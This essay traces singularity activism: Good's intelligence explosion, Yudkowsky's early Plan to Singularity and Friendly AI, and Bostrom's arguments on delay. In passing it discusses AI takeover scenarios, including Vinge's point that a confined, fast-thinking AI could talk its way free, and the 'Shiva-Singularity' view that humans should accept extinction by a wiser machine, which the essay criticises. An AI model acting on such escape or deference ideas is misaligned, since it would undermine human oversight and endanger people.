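# Singularity activism: what it means to campaign for a good technological singularity

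## What a singularity is and what it means to campaign for one

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which machines, or humans with enhanced minds, exceed human intelligence and change becomes too fast for people to predict or control. Writers on it usually expect it to produce a superintelligence, an intellect that far surpasses the best humans in nearly every field. Most people who discuss the singularity only forecast or dismiss it, but a smaller number try to influence it by raising money, founding institutes or lobbying governments. Singularity activism is this organised effort to make the singularity happen and go well.

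Singularity activists all say they want a positive singularity, one whose outcome is good for humanity, but they agree on little else. They dispute what "good" requires and whether to hasten the singularity, steer it or hold it back. Much of the argument is about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanently destroying humanity's potential. A permanent tyranny would therefore be an existential catastrophe even if everyone survived it.

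### Three ideas with one name

The word goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann. His colleague Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation in which von Neumann described technology speeding up towards "some essential singularity" in history, after which human affairs as we know them could not continue. Von Neumann seems to have had ordinary technical progress in mind. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) narrowed the word to the creation of minds greater than human ones. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, thought that without superhuman minds the world would get only a glut of technical riches. Later writers broadened the word again. Yudkowsky (2007) complained that people were confusing three separate theories, which he distinguished as accelerating change, the event horizon and the intelligence explosion. Eliezer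 Yudkowsky is an AI theorist who co-founded the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that set out in 2000 to create a beneficial superintelligence.

Accelerating change is the theory of the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who popularized it in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. Kurzweil defines the singularity as a period of change so fast and deep that "human life will be irreversibly transformed". He argues that information technology grows exponentially, so the next twenty years will bring far more change than the last twenty, though people expect about the same amount. A quantity that doubles every two years grows 32-fold in ten years and about 1,000-fold in twenty, and a straight-line projection from the recent past misses nearly all of that growth. He expects biological and machine intelligence to merge until most "human" intelligence is non-biological, and the *Singularity* entry in the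 wiki of LessWrong, a web forum on rationality and AI, gives his date for the singularity as 2045. Kurzweil also places humanity near the "knee" of the curve, where it turns from almost flat to almost vertical. This part of his case is weak, because an exponential curve has no special bend, and the place where one seems to appear depends on the scale of the graph. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote a standard AI textbook, raise a stronger objection, which is that improvement in any one technology tends to follow an S-curve, fast at first and then level. Kurzweil's forecast therefore needs a new technology to take over each time an old one levels off.

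Vinge's theory, the event horizon, is that existing models of the world become useless once superhuman intelligence appears. He listed four routes to it: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so, interfaces so close that their users count as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. The strong form of his claim is that nobody can predict anything about a world that smarter minds run. That would make activism pointless, because nobody can aim at an outcome they cannot foresee at all. Yudkowsky illustrates this form with Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, whose moves a person could predict only by playing at its level. But a spectator who cannot guess a single move can still predict that Deep Blue will win, because its programmers built it to win. Anyone who hopes to shape a singularity similarly relies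 on being able to predict the result without predicting the steps that lead to it.

The intelligence explosion is the oldest of the three theories. I. J. Good, a British statistician who had broken German codes alongside Alan Turing in the Second World War, gave the classic statement in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good 1966, though later writers usually date it to 1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design better ones still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell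 us how to keep it under control". The documentary filmmaker James Barrat points out in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that quotations often drop this condition. Muehlhauser (2012) says in *AI Risk & Opportunity* that Good described the mechanism as early as 1959, and that Turing warned in 1951 that people should at some stage "expect the machines to take control".

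Whether such a loop runs away depends on its rate of return. Yudkowsky compares the loop to a nuclear chain reaction. Suppose that each improvement to an AI leads, on average, to *k* further improvements of similar size. If *k* is 0.8, one improvement leads to 0.8 more, then 0.64, and so on, for a total of 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 improvements before the series dies out. If *k* is 1.2, the twentieth round alone produces about 38 improvements, and every later round produces more. A machine that improves itself therefore runs away only if *k* stays above 1 even as the easy improvements are used up.

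There may also be several loops that run at different speeds. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* separates AI that writes better AI software, AI that also designs better chips, and AI that also automates chip production. The software loop has the shortest delays, because training a new model takes less time than building a factory, and AI will probably automate it first. If software alone falls short of the threshold, adding chip design might still be enough to reach it. In a 2017 survey of machine-learning researchers who had published at two leading conferences, 29 per cent thought it likely or quite likely that the whole argument was broadly correct, and 50 per cent thought it unlikely or quite unlikely. The survey predates every system that can now do a useful share of AI research.

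Yudkowsky observes that the three theories support one another in their mild forms but contradict one another in their strong forms. A forecaster who extends Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) to 2099 claims to predict events beyond Vinge's horizon. The forecaster also assumes that progress will keep its old pace after smarter minds take over the work, which Good's feedback rules out. For campaigners, smooth exponential growth would mean decades of warning and little for a small group to do. A sudden explosion would give little warning, and whoever built the first self-improving system might decide the outcome for everyone.

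### From believer to activist

Mark Plus coined the word "Singularitarian" in 1991 to mean someone who believes in the concept of a singularity. His definition did not require believers to act on that belief. Plus belonged to the Extropians, a group whose founder, More (2001), defined them as people who sought to overcome human limits, live indefinitely and become more intelligent.

Yudkowsky wanted a word for people who campaigned for a singularity, and he chose "singularitarian". In a later remark that the Alignment Forum reproduces, he says that he asked Plus for "ownership of the word", got it, and defined it "to involve activism". *LIST: Singularitarians* (Yudkowsky, 1999) announced a mailing list for the new movement in April of that year, and Yudkowsky kept the right to approve each subscriber. *The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000) defined a singularitarian as "one who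 acts to increase the chance of a Singularity", and the movement used that definition. By December 2001, More was listing "singularitarian" among the obvious terms he had yet to add to his Extropian lexicon.

The stricter meaning of "Singularitarian" did not last. Kurzweil's 2005 book, which has a chapter titled "Ich bin ein Singularitarian", defines a Singularitarian as anyone who understands the singularity and has reflected on what it means for their own life. This definition doesn't require any activism. LessWrong's *Singularitarianism* records a still looser use, for anyone who predicts that a singularity will happen. It adds that Yudkowsky suggested, perhaps as a joke, that the original activists rename themselves "Elder Singularitarians". The futurist David Wood, who has the word on his business card, uses it for a set of views about artificial general intelligence, which he lays out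 in Transpolitica's *The Singularitarian Stance*. Yudkowsky eventually told readers of his website to forget the word "Singularity" because it had picked up too many unsavoury connotations.

Yudkowsky's test of action is still the useful one for a history of campaigns, though it includes people he would not have counted in 2000, such as those who campaign to stop superintelligence. They also believe that a singularity is possible and act to change whether and how it happens.

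### Singularity as a cause area

Activists compete with every other good cause for money and workers. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to find where a given amount of effort does the most good, offers a common way to argue about which causes should get more. Effective altruists call each problem they compare a cause area, and they judge it by multiplying three factors: scale (how large the problem is), neglectedness (how little others spend on it) and tractability (how far extra effort would help). The example below uses invented numbers and measures good in years of healthy life.

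| | Disease programme | Singularity campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Scale: good from solving 1% of the problem | 100,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Tractability: % of the problem solved by 1% more resources | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Neglectedness: % more resources from an extra $1 million | 0.1 (others spend $1 billion) | 10 (others spend $10 million) |
| Good from an extra $1 million | 1,000 | 100,000 |

The campaign scores 100 times higher even though its problem is 100 times harder to make progress on. The scale figure is so large because it includes existential risk, and extinction would also prevent the lives of everyone who might have lived later. But the result depends on the tractability figure, which nobody can measure. If the true value is 100 times lower, the two causes tie. If the campaign is as likely to make the outcome worse as better, its expected tractability is zero, and so is the product, however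 large the scale. Neglectedness also depends on what the campaign demands. Companies already spend heavily on building more capable AI, so a donation to speed that up adds almost nothing in proportion, while the same donation to a small field of safety research could noticeably increase its funding.

### Four things to ask for

Campaigners can try to hasten the event. Good began his paper with the claim that human survival "depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine". Barrat explains that Good saw problems, including the nuclear arms race and pollution, that he thought only better thinking could solve. Yudkowsky's *The Plan to Singularity* set 2010 as its target date and rated 2005 as better, and effective accelerationism, a movement prominent since 2023, calls for AI to advance as fast as possible. The case for haste needs two premises, that waiting is dangerous or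 has other drawbacks and that the machine will act in humanity's interests. Good argued for the first premise but offered only his proviso for the second.

Steering means accepting that the event will probably come and working on how it starts. The Singularity Institute described its aim as making the consequences of an intelligence explosion "good rather than bad", and reasoned that intervention would be pointless if the outcome were already fixed. Vinge compared humanity to someone who sets off an avalanche and can choose the first small push, but doesn't know which one is right. Yudkowsky uses the example of Gandhi to explain why the starting conditions could have lasting effects. Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he does not now want people to die. A mind able to rewrite itself should likewise tend to keep its original goals, so the goals of the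 first such mind may have a large effect on what follows.

Vinge doubted the obvious methods of control. One is to confine the machine and only take its advice. If it thought a million times faster than its keepers, each minute of theirs would give it almost two years to compose advice that would also set it free. Another is to build in strict rules. He thought rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less capable, so competitors would build the dangerous kind. An agreement among competitors would weaken his objection to rules, but his objection to confinement would apply even if there were only one developer.

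Other campaigners want to slow the event or stop it. Vinge thought this hopeless because every advance in automation brings such an economic and military advantage that a ban "merely assures that someone else will get them first". This is a strong argument against one country banning AI alone but a weaker one against a treaty with inspections, although Vinge believed progress would continue even if every government feared it. The argument also has little bearing on delay, which can be worth having when prevention is impossible.

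The remaining aim is to settle what a good outcome would be, since a campaign to steer the singularity needs to know what to steer towards. Vinge imagined machines that grant people "every safe wish (whatever that means)", but it is hard to say which wishes are safe. He thought extinction might not be the worst possibility, because a posthuman world might keep human-level minds as components in larger systems. Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* was an early attempt to say what people might wish to do with a Friendly AI, his name for an AI whose goals stay beneficial to humans as it improves itself.

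"Positive" and "soon" are therefore separate demands, and they can conflict. Suppose other dangers, such as nuclear war, carry a 0.5 per cent chance of ending civilisation each year. Ten years of delay would then carry about a 5 per cent risk that civilisation ends before a superintelligence is built. If a superintelligence built today had a 60 per cent chance of turning out well, the delay would improve humanity's prospects only if it raised that chance above 63 per cent. A decade of successful safety research might raise it much further, but waiting alone would not raise it. Good came to doubt that the machines would be docile, though he still expected an intelligence explosion. In a biographical note of 1998, which Barrat found among Good's papers, he wrote that he now suspected the word "survival" in his opening sentence should be "extinction", because international competition would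 prevent people from stopping the machines from taking over.

### How close the loop was in late 2026

By late 2026 several developers were saying that the singularity had begun. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in July that "we are now in the singularity", and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund in October that it had begun that year. Altman also described one continuous exponential with no decisive tipping point, which is closer to Kurzweil's singularity than to Good's. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, more cautiously, placed humanity "in the foothills of the singularity". None of these remarks shows that AI had closed Good's loop, which sustains itself only if each improvement leads, on average, to at least one more without people doing the work in between.

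## Yudkowsky's Plan to Singularity, 1999 to 2001

Eliezer Yudkowsky was 20 when he published *The Plan to Singularity*, the first written campaign plan for a singularity. He announced it on 1 January 2000 in the mailing-list post *SITE* (Yudkowsky, 2000) and gave 2010 as the target date, "assuming we get started soon". The plan is as long as a short book and covers programming languages, charity law, fundraising, publicity and what to do after a nuclear war. Yudkowsky called it an "interventionist timeline" because he was describing how to change the future, not predicting it. In a companion document, *The Singularitarian Principles*, he gave his reasons for wanting a singularity quickly. He revised both until April 2001, and by then he had dropped parts of the plan and begun to doubt one of the beliefs behind it.

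### An AI industry first

Yudkowsky wanted to build a "seed AI", a program that starts out less intelligent than a person but can set off Good's loop of self-improvement. He thought that no single team had the resources to write one, because a mind would need a huge amount of original design. In *The Plan to Singularity* he therefore proposed to start an industry whose members would do most of the work for their own reasons, as companies and hobbyists had when they built the World Wide Web on a few shared standards.

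The shared standard in this case would be Aicore, a general reasoning program. Yudkowsky would release it as open-source software, which anyone may use, inspect and improve. Programmers would write modules for particular subjects, such as cash-flow analysis, and Aicore would plan, predict and look for causes within each subject. Companies would adopt it, he argued, because it would make software cheaper to write and debug. By his figure, information technology accounted for half of all capital spending in the United States, so even a modest saving would be worth a lot. A new programming language called Flare would make programs easier for an AI to read.

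Writing software was also the skill a self-improving machine would need. Once Aicore could translate any program into any language and make it run faster, it could do the same to its own code. Yudkowsky expected this alone to produce a superbly optimised program with no new purposes or ideas, so a central research project, Elisson, would have to add creativity. If Elisson then seemed able to reach the Singularity, the institute would run it on its own computers or spend a couple of million dollars renting a supercomputer for a few days.

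He expected the rest to be quick, and thought the AI would pass through the human level without stopping. It would then need between a couple of hours and a couple of weeks to develop molecular nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things atom by atom and can copy themselves. These machines would spread across the world, disable nuclear weapons and shut down riots. The plan was a race to build AI before nanotechnology, and its last step was for the AI to build nanotechnology.

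Yudkowsky allowed about four years for Aicore to gain a substantial number of users, which he admitted made his "Singularity 2005" T-shirt "a touch unrealistic". That left six years for everything else. His evidence that the programme could work was thin. Flare was half a megabyte of notes, and Aicore was an idea with no design. He relied on one precedent, Eurisko, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat that had done some original work in games and chip design. He was right that programming would become a major commercial use of AI. But he rejected the idea that a few simple principles and a lot of hardware would produce a mind, and the neural networks that now write software were built in roughly that way.

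### Money and readers

The plan called for a nonprofit, which did not yet exist, to pay for all this. Yudkowsky sketched how it would grow as money came in. He stressed that even the order of magnitude of his figures was a guess.

| Stage | Money | What it would pay for |
|---|---|---|
| Skeleton institute | $1,000 to $12,000 | Legal work, a board of directors and the right to apply for grants |
| Short term | $100,000 to $1 million | Two full-time programmers, one on Flare and one (Yudkowsky) on Aicore |
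| Middle term | About $10 million | Development teams, paid writers, conventions and an office |
| Long term | $100 million to $1 billion or more | The Elisson project, supporting research and mass publicity |

He thought an institute in the middle tier could get as far as it needed to with unlimited time, and that the last tier was for beating the deadline. He ruled out venture capital, because investors would insist on owning the code and he would lose the volunteers. He expected little from small donors, since even charities that seek small gifts usually get 80 per cent of their money from a few large ones. He hoped instead that the singularity would become the favourite cause of Silicon Valley's millionaires, a movement he called the "Silicon Crusade".

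Yudkowsky planned to recruit just as selectively. He would give internet tycoons and programmers the whole message, and give a gentler one to other technology enthusiasts, from science-fiction fans to readers of *Wired*. He saw most other people as a possible source of trouble, and worried about the reactions of politicians, Greenpeace, television reporters, televangelists, the middle class and truck drivers who had lost their jobs, among others. If the singularity could arrive without ever becoming a question of public policy, he wrote, "I think maybe we should" let it. He doubted this would be possible, because someone else would spread the idea if he did not, so he considered the ethics of leaving "the average guy" out of it "somewhat moot". He also expected opposition from governments and part of the public, and was prepared to resist or evade regulation.

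Yudkowsky assumed that at least 1,000 people had to read an article, not just visit a web page, to produce one person who would really help. He expected an audience already comfortable with advanced technology to produce about ten times as many helpers per reader. On these figures, an article with 50,000 readers would bring in 50 helpers from the general public or 500 from a well-chosen magazine. He based the ratio on his experience with one of his own websites, so it was little more than an anecdote. The Singularity Institute later began holding conferences, and its *Strategic Plan* (2011) put attendance at the annual one at about 1,000.

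Yudkowsky also set rules for writing to newcomers. An article for them could mention AI and nanotechnology but should leave out godlike machines, which interested readers would find later by following links. The writer must not lie, however, and a reader who went on to learn the whole story should not feel cheated. The writer also must not get people attached to the hope of utopia and then use that attachment to persuade them that there were no risks.

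These rules still left a lot to the writer's judgement. Yudkowsky thought that a few kindly people with enhanced minds and a machine that rebuilds the Solar System differed only in how much they would shock the reader. Many readers would consider the difference between the two the main thing they needed to know before offering their support.

### Engineers and voters

*The Plan to Singularity* describes a "nightmare scenario" inside the institute. The board of directors loses its nerve when the AI is ready to run, or meddles with the design and demands something like Isaac Asimov's fictional Laws of Robotics, which Yudkowsky thought unworkable. He asked who should decide how to program the final AI and answered, "Well, me, of course." His more impartial answer was whoever knew most about the AI. He thought such a person would be unlikely to do anything "blatantly suicidal", and considered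 that safe enough.

Yudkowsky rejected voting for the same reason he distrusted the board. A vote would only move power to whoever chose the voters. If the movement's members could vote on the AI's goals, he saw no way to explain why the government or every television commentator should not have a say too. He concluded that decisions about the goals were "ultimately, engineering questions" and should be left to the same engineers who would make them if they were less important.

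This argument confuses the question of how to give a machine a goal that it will keep with the question of who should choose that goal. The first question takes an engineer to answer, but skill in programming does not qualify anyone to choose a goal on behalf of the six billion people then alive. Yudkowsky meant his question about the government to show where voting would lead, but people outside the movement could fairly ask him the same question.

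His practical safeguard was to make it easy for staff to leave. The code would be open and the accounts public, and departing staff could take the institute's contacts with them. If the board tried to interfere, the engineers could set up a rival institute. This would protect the engineers from the board, but it would give nobody protection from the engineers. It could also make a mistake more likely, because a cautious group that refused to run the AI could not stop a bolder one from leaving with the code and running it.

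Yudkowsky gave up much of this within months. He founded the Singularity Institute with Brian and Sabine Atkins in July 2000, then added a note to the plan warning that much of it was obsolete. A private research team would now design the seed AI, probably without an AI industry or open-source development. He attributed the change to a better theory of how to build one. Yudkowsky (2000) had announced that theory in May in another *SITE* post, claiming that "the theory of general intelligence has arrived". That claim was wrong. The change also weakened his safeguard, because engineers cannot simply leave with code that belongs to their employer.

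### What a Singularitarian had to accept

*The Singularitarian Principles* set out what members of the movement were supposed to have in common. Yudkowsky had first tried to write principles so exact that they would apply even to an AI that joined the cause. Most needed so many qualifications that they stopped being interesting, and he kept only four as part of the definition.

The principle of Singularity concerns the event itself, and members could disagree about what would follow it. One might expect only enormous economic growth that ended poverty, and another might expect machines to turn the whole planet into computers. Yudkowsky thought both should divide their efforts about the same way. That is doubtful, because the first will worry about jobs and income and the second about whether people survive.

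Activism requires members to act on the belief, and Yudkowsky treated activism as a matter of degree. A person who helped when a chance came along scored 25 per cent, one who looked for chances scored 50, and one who made plans and created chances scored 80. He added that willingness to act counted too, because at that time many members could only wait.

Under Ultratechnology, the singularity had to be a natural event that people bring about by technical means. "If you do it by chanting a spell, it's magic," Yudkowsky explained, whereas pressing a button is technology. A new philosophy of life did not count as greater intelligence, however wise it made people, because it involved no change of hardware. A member could have religious reasons for wanting a singularity as long as those reasons did not affect the engineering. He expected the idea to attract cranks if it became well known, and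 he wanted a rule to keep them out.

Globalism means that members must be willing to share the fate of everyone else. Yudkowsky said that someone who wants to become a god and leave the rest of humanity behind is not a Singularitarian, just as someone who wants liberty only for himself is not a libertarian. The principle does not require kindness, so members could be in it "for the godhood" if everyone else could have godhood too. They could even believe that the singularity would exterminate humanity, provided they expected to die as well. A member who thought the first group to build an AI would control the universe had to be willing to let another member build it.

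None of the four principles requires the singularity to be good. Yudkowsky put the hope for a good singularity in a separate principle, Apotheosis, which describes endless growth in mind and character for every human being. He presented it as a common opinion within the movement, not a condition of membership. Solidarity and Nonsuppression, which contain most of his argument for speed, were also optional.

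### The case for speed

Yudkowsky wanted to reach the Singularity quickly before he had a plan for doing so. *Sites*, an earlier post about his web pages, gives the "Interim Meaning Of Life" as "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" By 2000 he had an argument for speed, which is spread over both documents and can be reduced to four premises.

- Humanity cannot stay as it is, because sooner or later someone will create either a superintelligence or a superweapon.
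- The superweapon will be nanotechnology, which will arrive before AI unless somebody speeds AI up.
- Delay would leave humanity with the same options, and many people would die of old age in the meantime.
- Attempts to suppress a dangerous technology only drive the work into worse hands.

**Superintelligence or superweapon.** The first premise is plausible over a long enough period, but it gives no reason to hurry. Yudkowsky pointed out that if humanity survives another thousand years, somebody will build an AI or tinker with the human brain whatever safeguards are in place. That does not mean it has to happen by 2010. He also appealed to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle that we see no sign of other civilisations although they seem to have had plenty of time to spread. He took it to mean that something happens to every intelligent species. Yet he admitted that he could not think of any outcome,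 good or bad, that would explain the empty sky, so the paradox gives no reason to prefer one outcome over another.

Yudkowsky preferred superintelligence to a superweapon because "at least intelligence can have conscience". But intelligence can also lack a conscience, and in the same document he described superintelligences that have no reason to be fond of people and might break them up for "spare atoms". Such a machine would also be a superweapon, so his premise supports building a superintelligence only if the builders can avoid making one of that kind.

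**The race against nanotechnology.** Yudkowsky's plan had a deadline because he feared that governments and other organisations would rush to turn nanotechnology into weapons, use them for blackmail or attack, and end up killing most or all of humanity. He argued that nuclear weapons had certain limits that made nuclear war unlikely, and that nanotechnological weapons lacked those limits. He admitted that he found it "difficult to visualize the specific descent into chaos", but he took the danger seriously enough to propose designs for survival stations in space.

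To work out which technology would come first, he estimated when each would arrive if work continued at its current pace and none of the others had already arrived. In *The Plan to Singularity* he put AI at 2020 and uploading (copying a human mind into a computer) at 2040. For nanotechnology he started from a prediction of 2015 by Eric Drexler, the engineer who had popularised the idea, and adjusted it to a 50 per cent chance by 2012 and a 95 per cent chance of arrival between 2002 and 2020. He later moved the midpoint to 2010 or earlier because of new discoveries and investment. AI was therefore about ten years behind nanotechnology, but he thought money and programmers could close the gap. Uploading was thirty years behind and harder to accelerate, so he thought it had no hope of arriving first.

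The forecast failed. His range left at most a 5 per cent chance that nanotechnology would come after 2020, but in 2026 nobody had yet built the self-copying molecular machines he had in mind, and AI, which he had expected to come second, was far ahead. One failed forecast does not prove that the method was bad. But Yudkowsky's own rule was to stop relying on this kind of planning when small changes in the assumptions would change the advice. His advice would change, because he thought nanotechnology might come as late as 2020, the same year as his estimate for AI, and in that case AI would need little or no acceleration.

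If Yudkowsky waited, nanotechnology might come early and destroy humanity, but the institute might also hurry to start an untested superintelligence to escape a danger that was still decades away. He discussed the first mistake at length and hardly considered the second, because he did not yet think of the AI itself as a likely cause of disaster.

Yudkowsky wrote that delaying the Singularity "would not alter the fundamental options facing the human species". It would also mean more deaths, since about 150,000 people died each day, or some 55 million a year. He mentioned that all four of his grandparents were still alive and that he wanted to keep them that way. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later calculated the losses from delay.

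But delay can change the odds even if it doesn't change the options. In the plan, Yudkowsky proposes comparing actions by multiplying the probability of each possible future by its value and adding up the results. In his example, one action leads to a 30 per cent chance of nanotechnological war and a 50 per cent chance of a singularity, while another lowers these figures to 20 and 45 per cent. He did not give the values, but if a singularity is worth 100, a war 0, and a future in which neither has happened yet *x*, the first action scores 50 + 0.2*x* and the second scores 45 + 0.35*x*. The second is then better whenever *x* is more than about 33.

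If humanity cannot stay as it is, *x* is the percentage chance that the world will later reach a singularity rather than a war. Leaving aside the people who die while waiting, the more cautious action is therefore better if that chance is above one in three. So Yudkowsky's first premise does not rule out delay. To do that, he would have needed to show that waiting makes the eventual outcome worse, and for that he relied mainly on what he thought would happen if anyone tried to enforce a delay.

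**Suppression.** Yudkowsky could have campaigned to slow nanotechnology, which would have made the race easier to win. Nonsuppression explains why he refused. Suppressing technology to steer the future, he wrote, was "like trying to steer a car by shooting out the tires". His practical reason was that a ban in Western democracies would leave the work to rogue states and terrorists. He also worried that fear would spread, and that a law on nanotechnology would soon lead to laws on every advanced technology, including AI. He saw a prisoner's dilemma among enthusiasts as well. For every one who loved AI and feared nanotechnology there was probably another who felt the opposite, and if they sabotaged each other, both would lose to people with less foresight. Finally, he thought he could not trust himself to know better than the people developing a technology.

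The prisoner's dilemma is a good argument against sabotage but a much weaker one against restraint, because both parties gain from an agreement that restrains them. The two camps could have agreed to slow both technologies. The appeal to modesty also fits poorly with Yudkowsky's plan to have a small team launch a machine that would take charge of the planet. If he could not know enough to delay a technology, it is hard to see how he knew enough to release one that nobody could recall.

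His most serious argument is the practical one, which he illustrated with nuclear weapons. If the democracies had refused to develop them in the Second World War, he wrote, they could have handed victory to Hitler. Germany never came close to a bomb, so this race too was partly against a danger that did not exist, although the Allies could not know that when they started. He accepted that governments should stop nuclear weapons from spreading and objected only to suppressing their development. But to stop a weapon from spreading, governments have to find and stop other countries that are developing it in secret. If they can do that, a ban on developing new weapons is not necessarily suicidal, and its success would depend on how easy the work was to hide.

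### A singularity that kills everyone

Yudkowsky's case for speed led him to argue that the Singularity might be a goal for all of humanity to share even if everyone knew for certain that any superintelligence would exterminate humanity. He called this scenario the "Shiva-Singularity", after the Hindu god of destruction. He did not think it likely and called it far less attractive than Apotheosis.

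Part of his reasoning was that the alternatives were also fatal. He thought dying in the creation of something better was "significantly less pointless than dying of old age or nanowar". This would make some sense if the only choice were between a superintelligence and a war that killed everyone, since the superintelligence would at least survive. But people who die of old age can leave children, and the comparison leaves out the many generations who could live if humanity never built the machine.

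He was also ready to defer to any mind cleverer than his own. He thought that every earlier thinker, including his past selves, had got the deepest questions wrong, and he assumed that he was wrong about some of them too. If superintelligences decided to break humanity up for its atoms, he thought they might be right, in which case people clever enough to understand the matter would "agree and commit suicide". His principle of Intelligence, also optional, treats intelligence as the essence of morality because all moral choices depend on thinking.

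*The Plan to Singularity* leads to a similar result for a different reason. Yudkowsky expected the world to destroy itself if nobody intervened, so he thought that nobody was in a position to be "picky" about what kind of singularity they got. This view undermines the plan's main protection against a bad AI, which was that engineers who understood the machine would not do anything suicidal. An engineer could believe that the AI would kill everyone, run it anyway, and still meet the movement's standards for a Singularitarian.

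The argument's weak point is its assumption that a mind that knows what is right will do it. Better reasoning may help a machine discover moral truths, if there are any, but the machine will act on them only if it already has some goal that makes them matter to it. A superintelligence that destroyed humanity for its atoms might just want atoms, in which case its intelligence would give people no reason to accept their deaths.

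### Friendly AI and the end of the plan

Yudkowsky began to see the problem while he was still revising these documents. In the April 2001 version of the *Principles*, he recalled once being sure that a superintelligent machine would also be "super-ethical", and that its ethics would look like kindness and love. He still thought the first was probably true, but he described the second as unknown now that "Friendly AI" had complicated things.

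A Friendly AI is one whose goals stay beneficial as it improves itself. The idea makes the AI's designers, rather than the AI, responsible for those goals. Under the earlier view, they only had to make the AI intelligent enough and then leave it alone. The idea of Friendly AI requires them to choose its goals as well, because greater intelligence makes a machine better at achieving whatever goals it has. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to be at least as good as people at moral philosophy, so that it could correct its designers' mistakes, rather than follow a list of prohibitions or one particular kind of altruism. In one version, it would respect the choices of every person and every other being that could think and feel.

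Yudkowsky worked out the idea of Friendly AI in *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), which runs to nearly 300 pages, but the work had not changed his mind about restraint. His chapter on policy marks "relinquishment", the proposal to give up dangerous technologies altogether, with a minus sign and "selective support" with a plus. The *Principles*, from the same spring, still called for a singularity "as fast as possible". At first, Yudkowsky wanted to make AI friendly without delaying the singularity.

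The task made the deadline harder to defend. If the AI's goals decide the outcome, building it first with the wrong goals saves no one. An extra year of work on the goals might then be worth more than a year's head start, depending on how near the other dangers are. Mistakes would also be harder to fix. If a mind holds on to its original goals, as in Yudkowsky's later Gandhi example, it will keep bad ones as well as good ones, and a superintelligence might not let anyone correct them.

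On his website, Yudkowsky later described everything he had written in 2002 or earlier as "completely obsolete", including *The Plan to Singularity*, the *Principles* and *Creating Friendly AI*. He also withdrew his support for the theory of AI set out in a 2002 book chapter, and no longer considered the theory useful for building an AI. A LessWrong reading list, *timeline of major eliezer yudkowsky publications*, treats everything he wrote about AI before 2006 as out of date.

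In autobiographical essays from 2008, known on LessWrong as the "Coming of Age" sequence, Yudkowsky traced his mistake to the belief that a sufficiently intelligent mind would work out what was right and do it. Once he gave up that belief, he no longer saw a fast singularity as the safe choice. The institute he had founded to build a superintelligence later called for a halt to efforts to build one.

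## Bostrom's arguments on the cost of delay

Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher who spent much of his career at Oxford, has twice calculated what would be lost by postponing a singularity, and reached opposite conclusions about whether a long delay is worthwhile. In 2003 he argued that a small gain in safety is worth a delay of millions of years. In 2026 he counted only people now alive and found that they would often do best to wait a few years at most, even if superintelligence might well kill them all. Yudkowsky had appealed to the number of people who die each day, but he never weighed those deaths against what a delay might gain.

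### Lives lost per second

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) began with the observation that stars give off energy that nobody uses. An advanced civilisation could use that energy to support worthwhile lives, so each year of delay in spreading into space means fewer such lives. He estimated this loss for the Virgo Supercluster, the cluster of galaxies that includes our own, assuming that its inhabitants would be minds running on computers.

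- The supercluster contains about 10¹³ stars (a 1 followed by 13 zeros).
- Computers built around one star could perform about 10⁴² operations a second.
- A human brain performs about 10¹⁷ operations a second or fewer, so each star could support 10²⁵ minds.
- All the stars together could support 10³⁸ lives in a century, or roughly 10²⁹ for every second of delay.

Bostrom made a second estimate for readers who doubted that computers could have minds, assuming ten billion biological humans around each star. On this estimate, each second of delay loses over ten trillion potential lives. He said his argument depended on the numbers being huge, not on their exact values.

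Bostrom's maxim for utilitarians, who want the greatest total well-being, was "Minimize existential risk!" He thought they should put this ahead of speed, even though bringing space settlement forward by one second would create more lives than any charity could save. Galaxies last for billions of years. If humanity could use them for one billion years, a year's delay would lose a billionth of that future, while extinction would lose all of it. Reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would therefore be worth as much as avoiding a delay of 10 million years, which is 1 per cent of a billion.

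This comparison depends on how long the future lasts, not on the number of stars, which multiplies the loss from delay and the loss from extinction equally. Later writers mostly kept the part of the argument about extinction. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Astronomical waste*, people who use the phrase now usually mean the loss from never expanding into space, not the loss from expanding late.

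On these premises, a ten-year delay would be worthwhile if it cut existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point. Delay could still be the wrong choice, because the risk from other dangers, such as nuclear war, adds up while humanity waits. A utilitarian who accepts Bostrom's argument should choose the safest pace, but activists disagree about which pace that is.

### How long the future lasts

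Economists usually discount the future, giving a benefit less weight the later it comes. Bostrom thought that the waste would still be enormous under "some degree of time-discounting". But his figure of 10 million years of delay for one percentage point of risk holds only if the discount rate is minute. If the future loses a fraction *d* of its value for each year of delay, reducing risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of about 0.01/*d* years. That is four months at a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, ten years at 0.1 per cent, and only 10,000 years even at one part in a million.

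Many philosophers reject this kind of discounting because the date of someone's suffering doesn't seem to affect how bad it is. A better reason to discount is that humanity may not be there to enjoy the benefit. The Stern Review of 2006, a study of the economics of climate change for the British government, discounted future well-being by 0.1 per cent a year for this reason.

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, developed a related objection in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023). If every century is equally valuable and carries the same risk of extinction, *r*, a civilisation that survives the present century can expect 1/*r* centuries, including the present one. Eliminating this century's risk would raise the chance of survival by *r*, so the expected gain would be *r* × 1/*r*, or one century. The gain is the same whether the risk is 20 per cent or 1 per cent, because a higher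 risk gives people more to remove but also shortens the future they would save.

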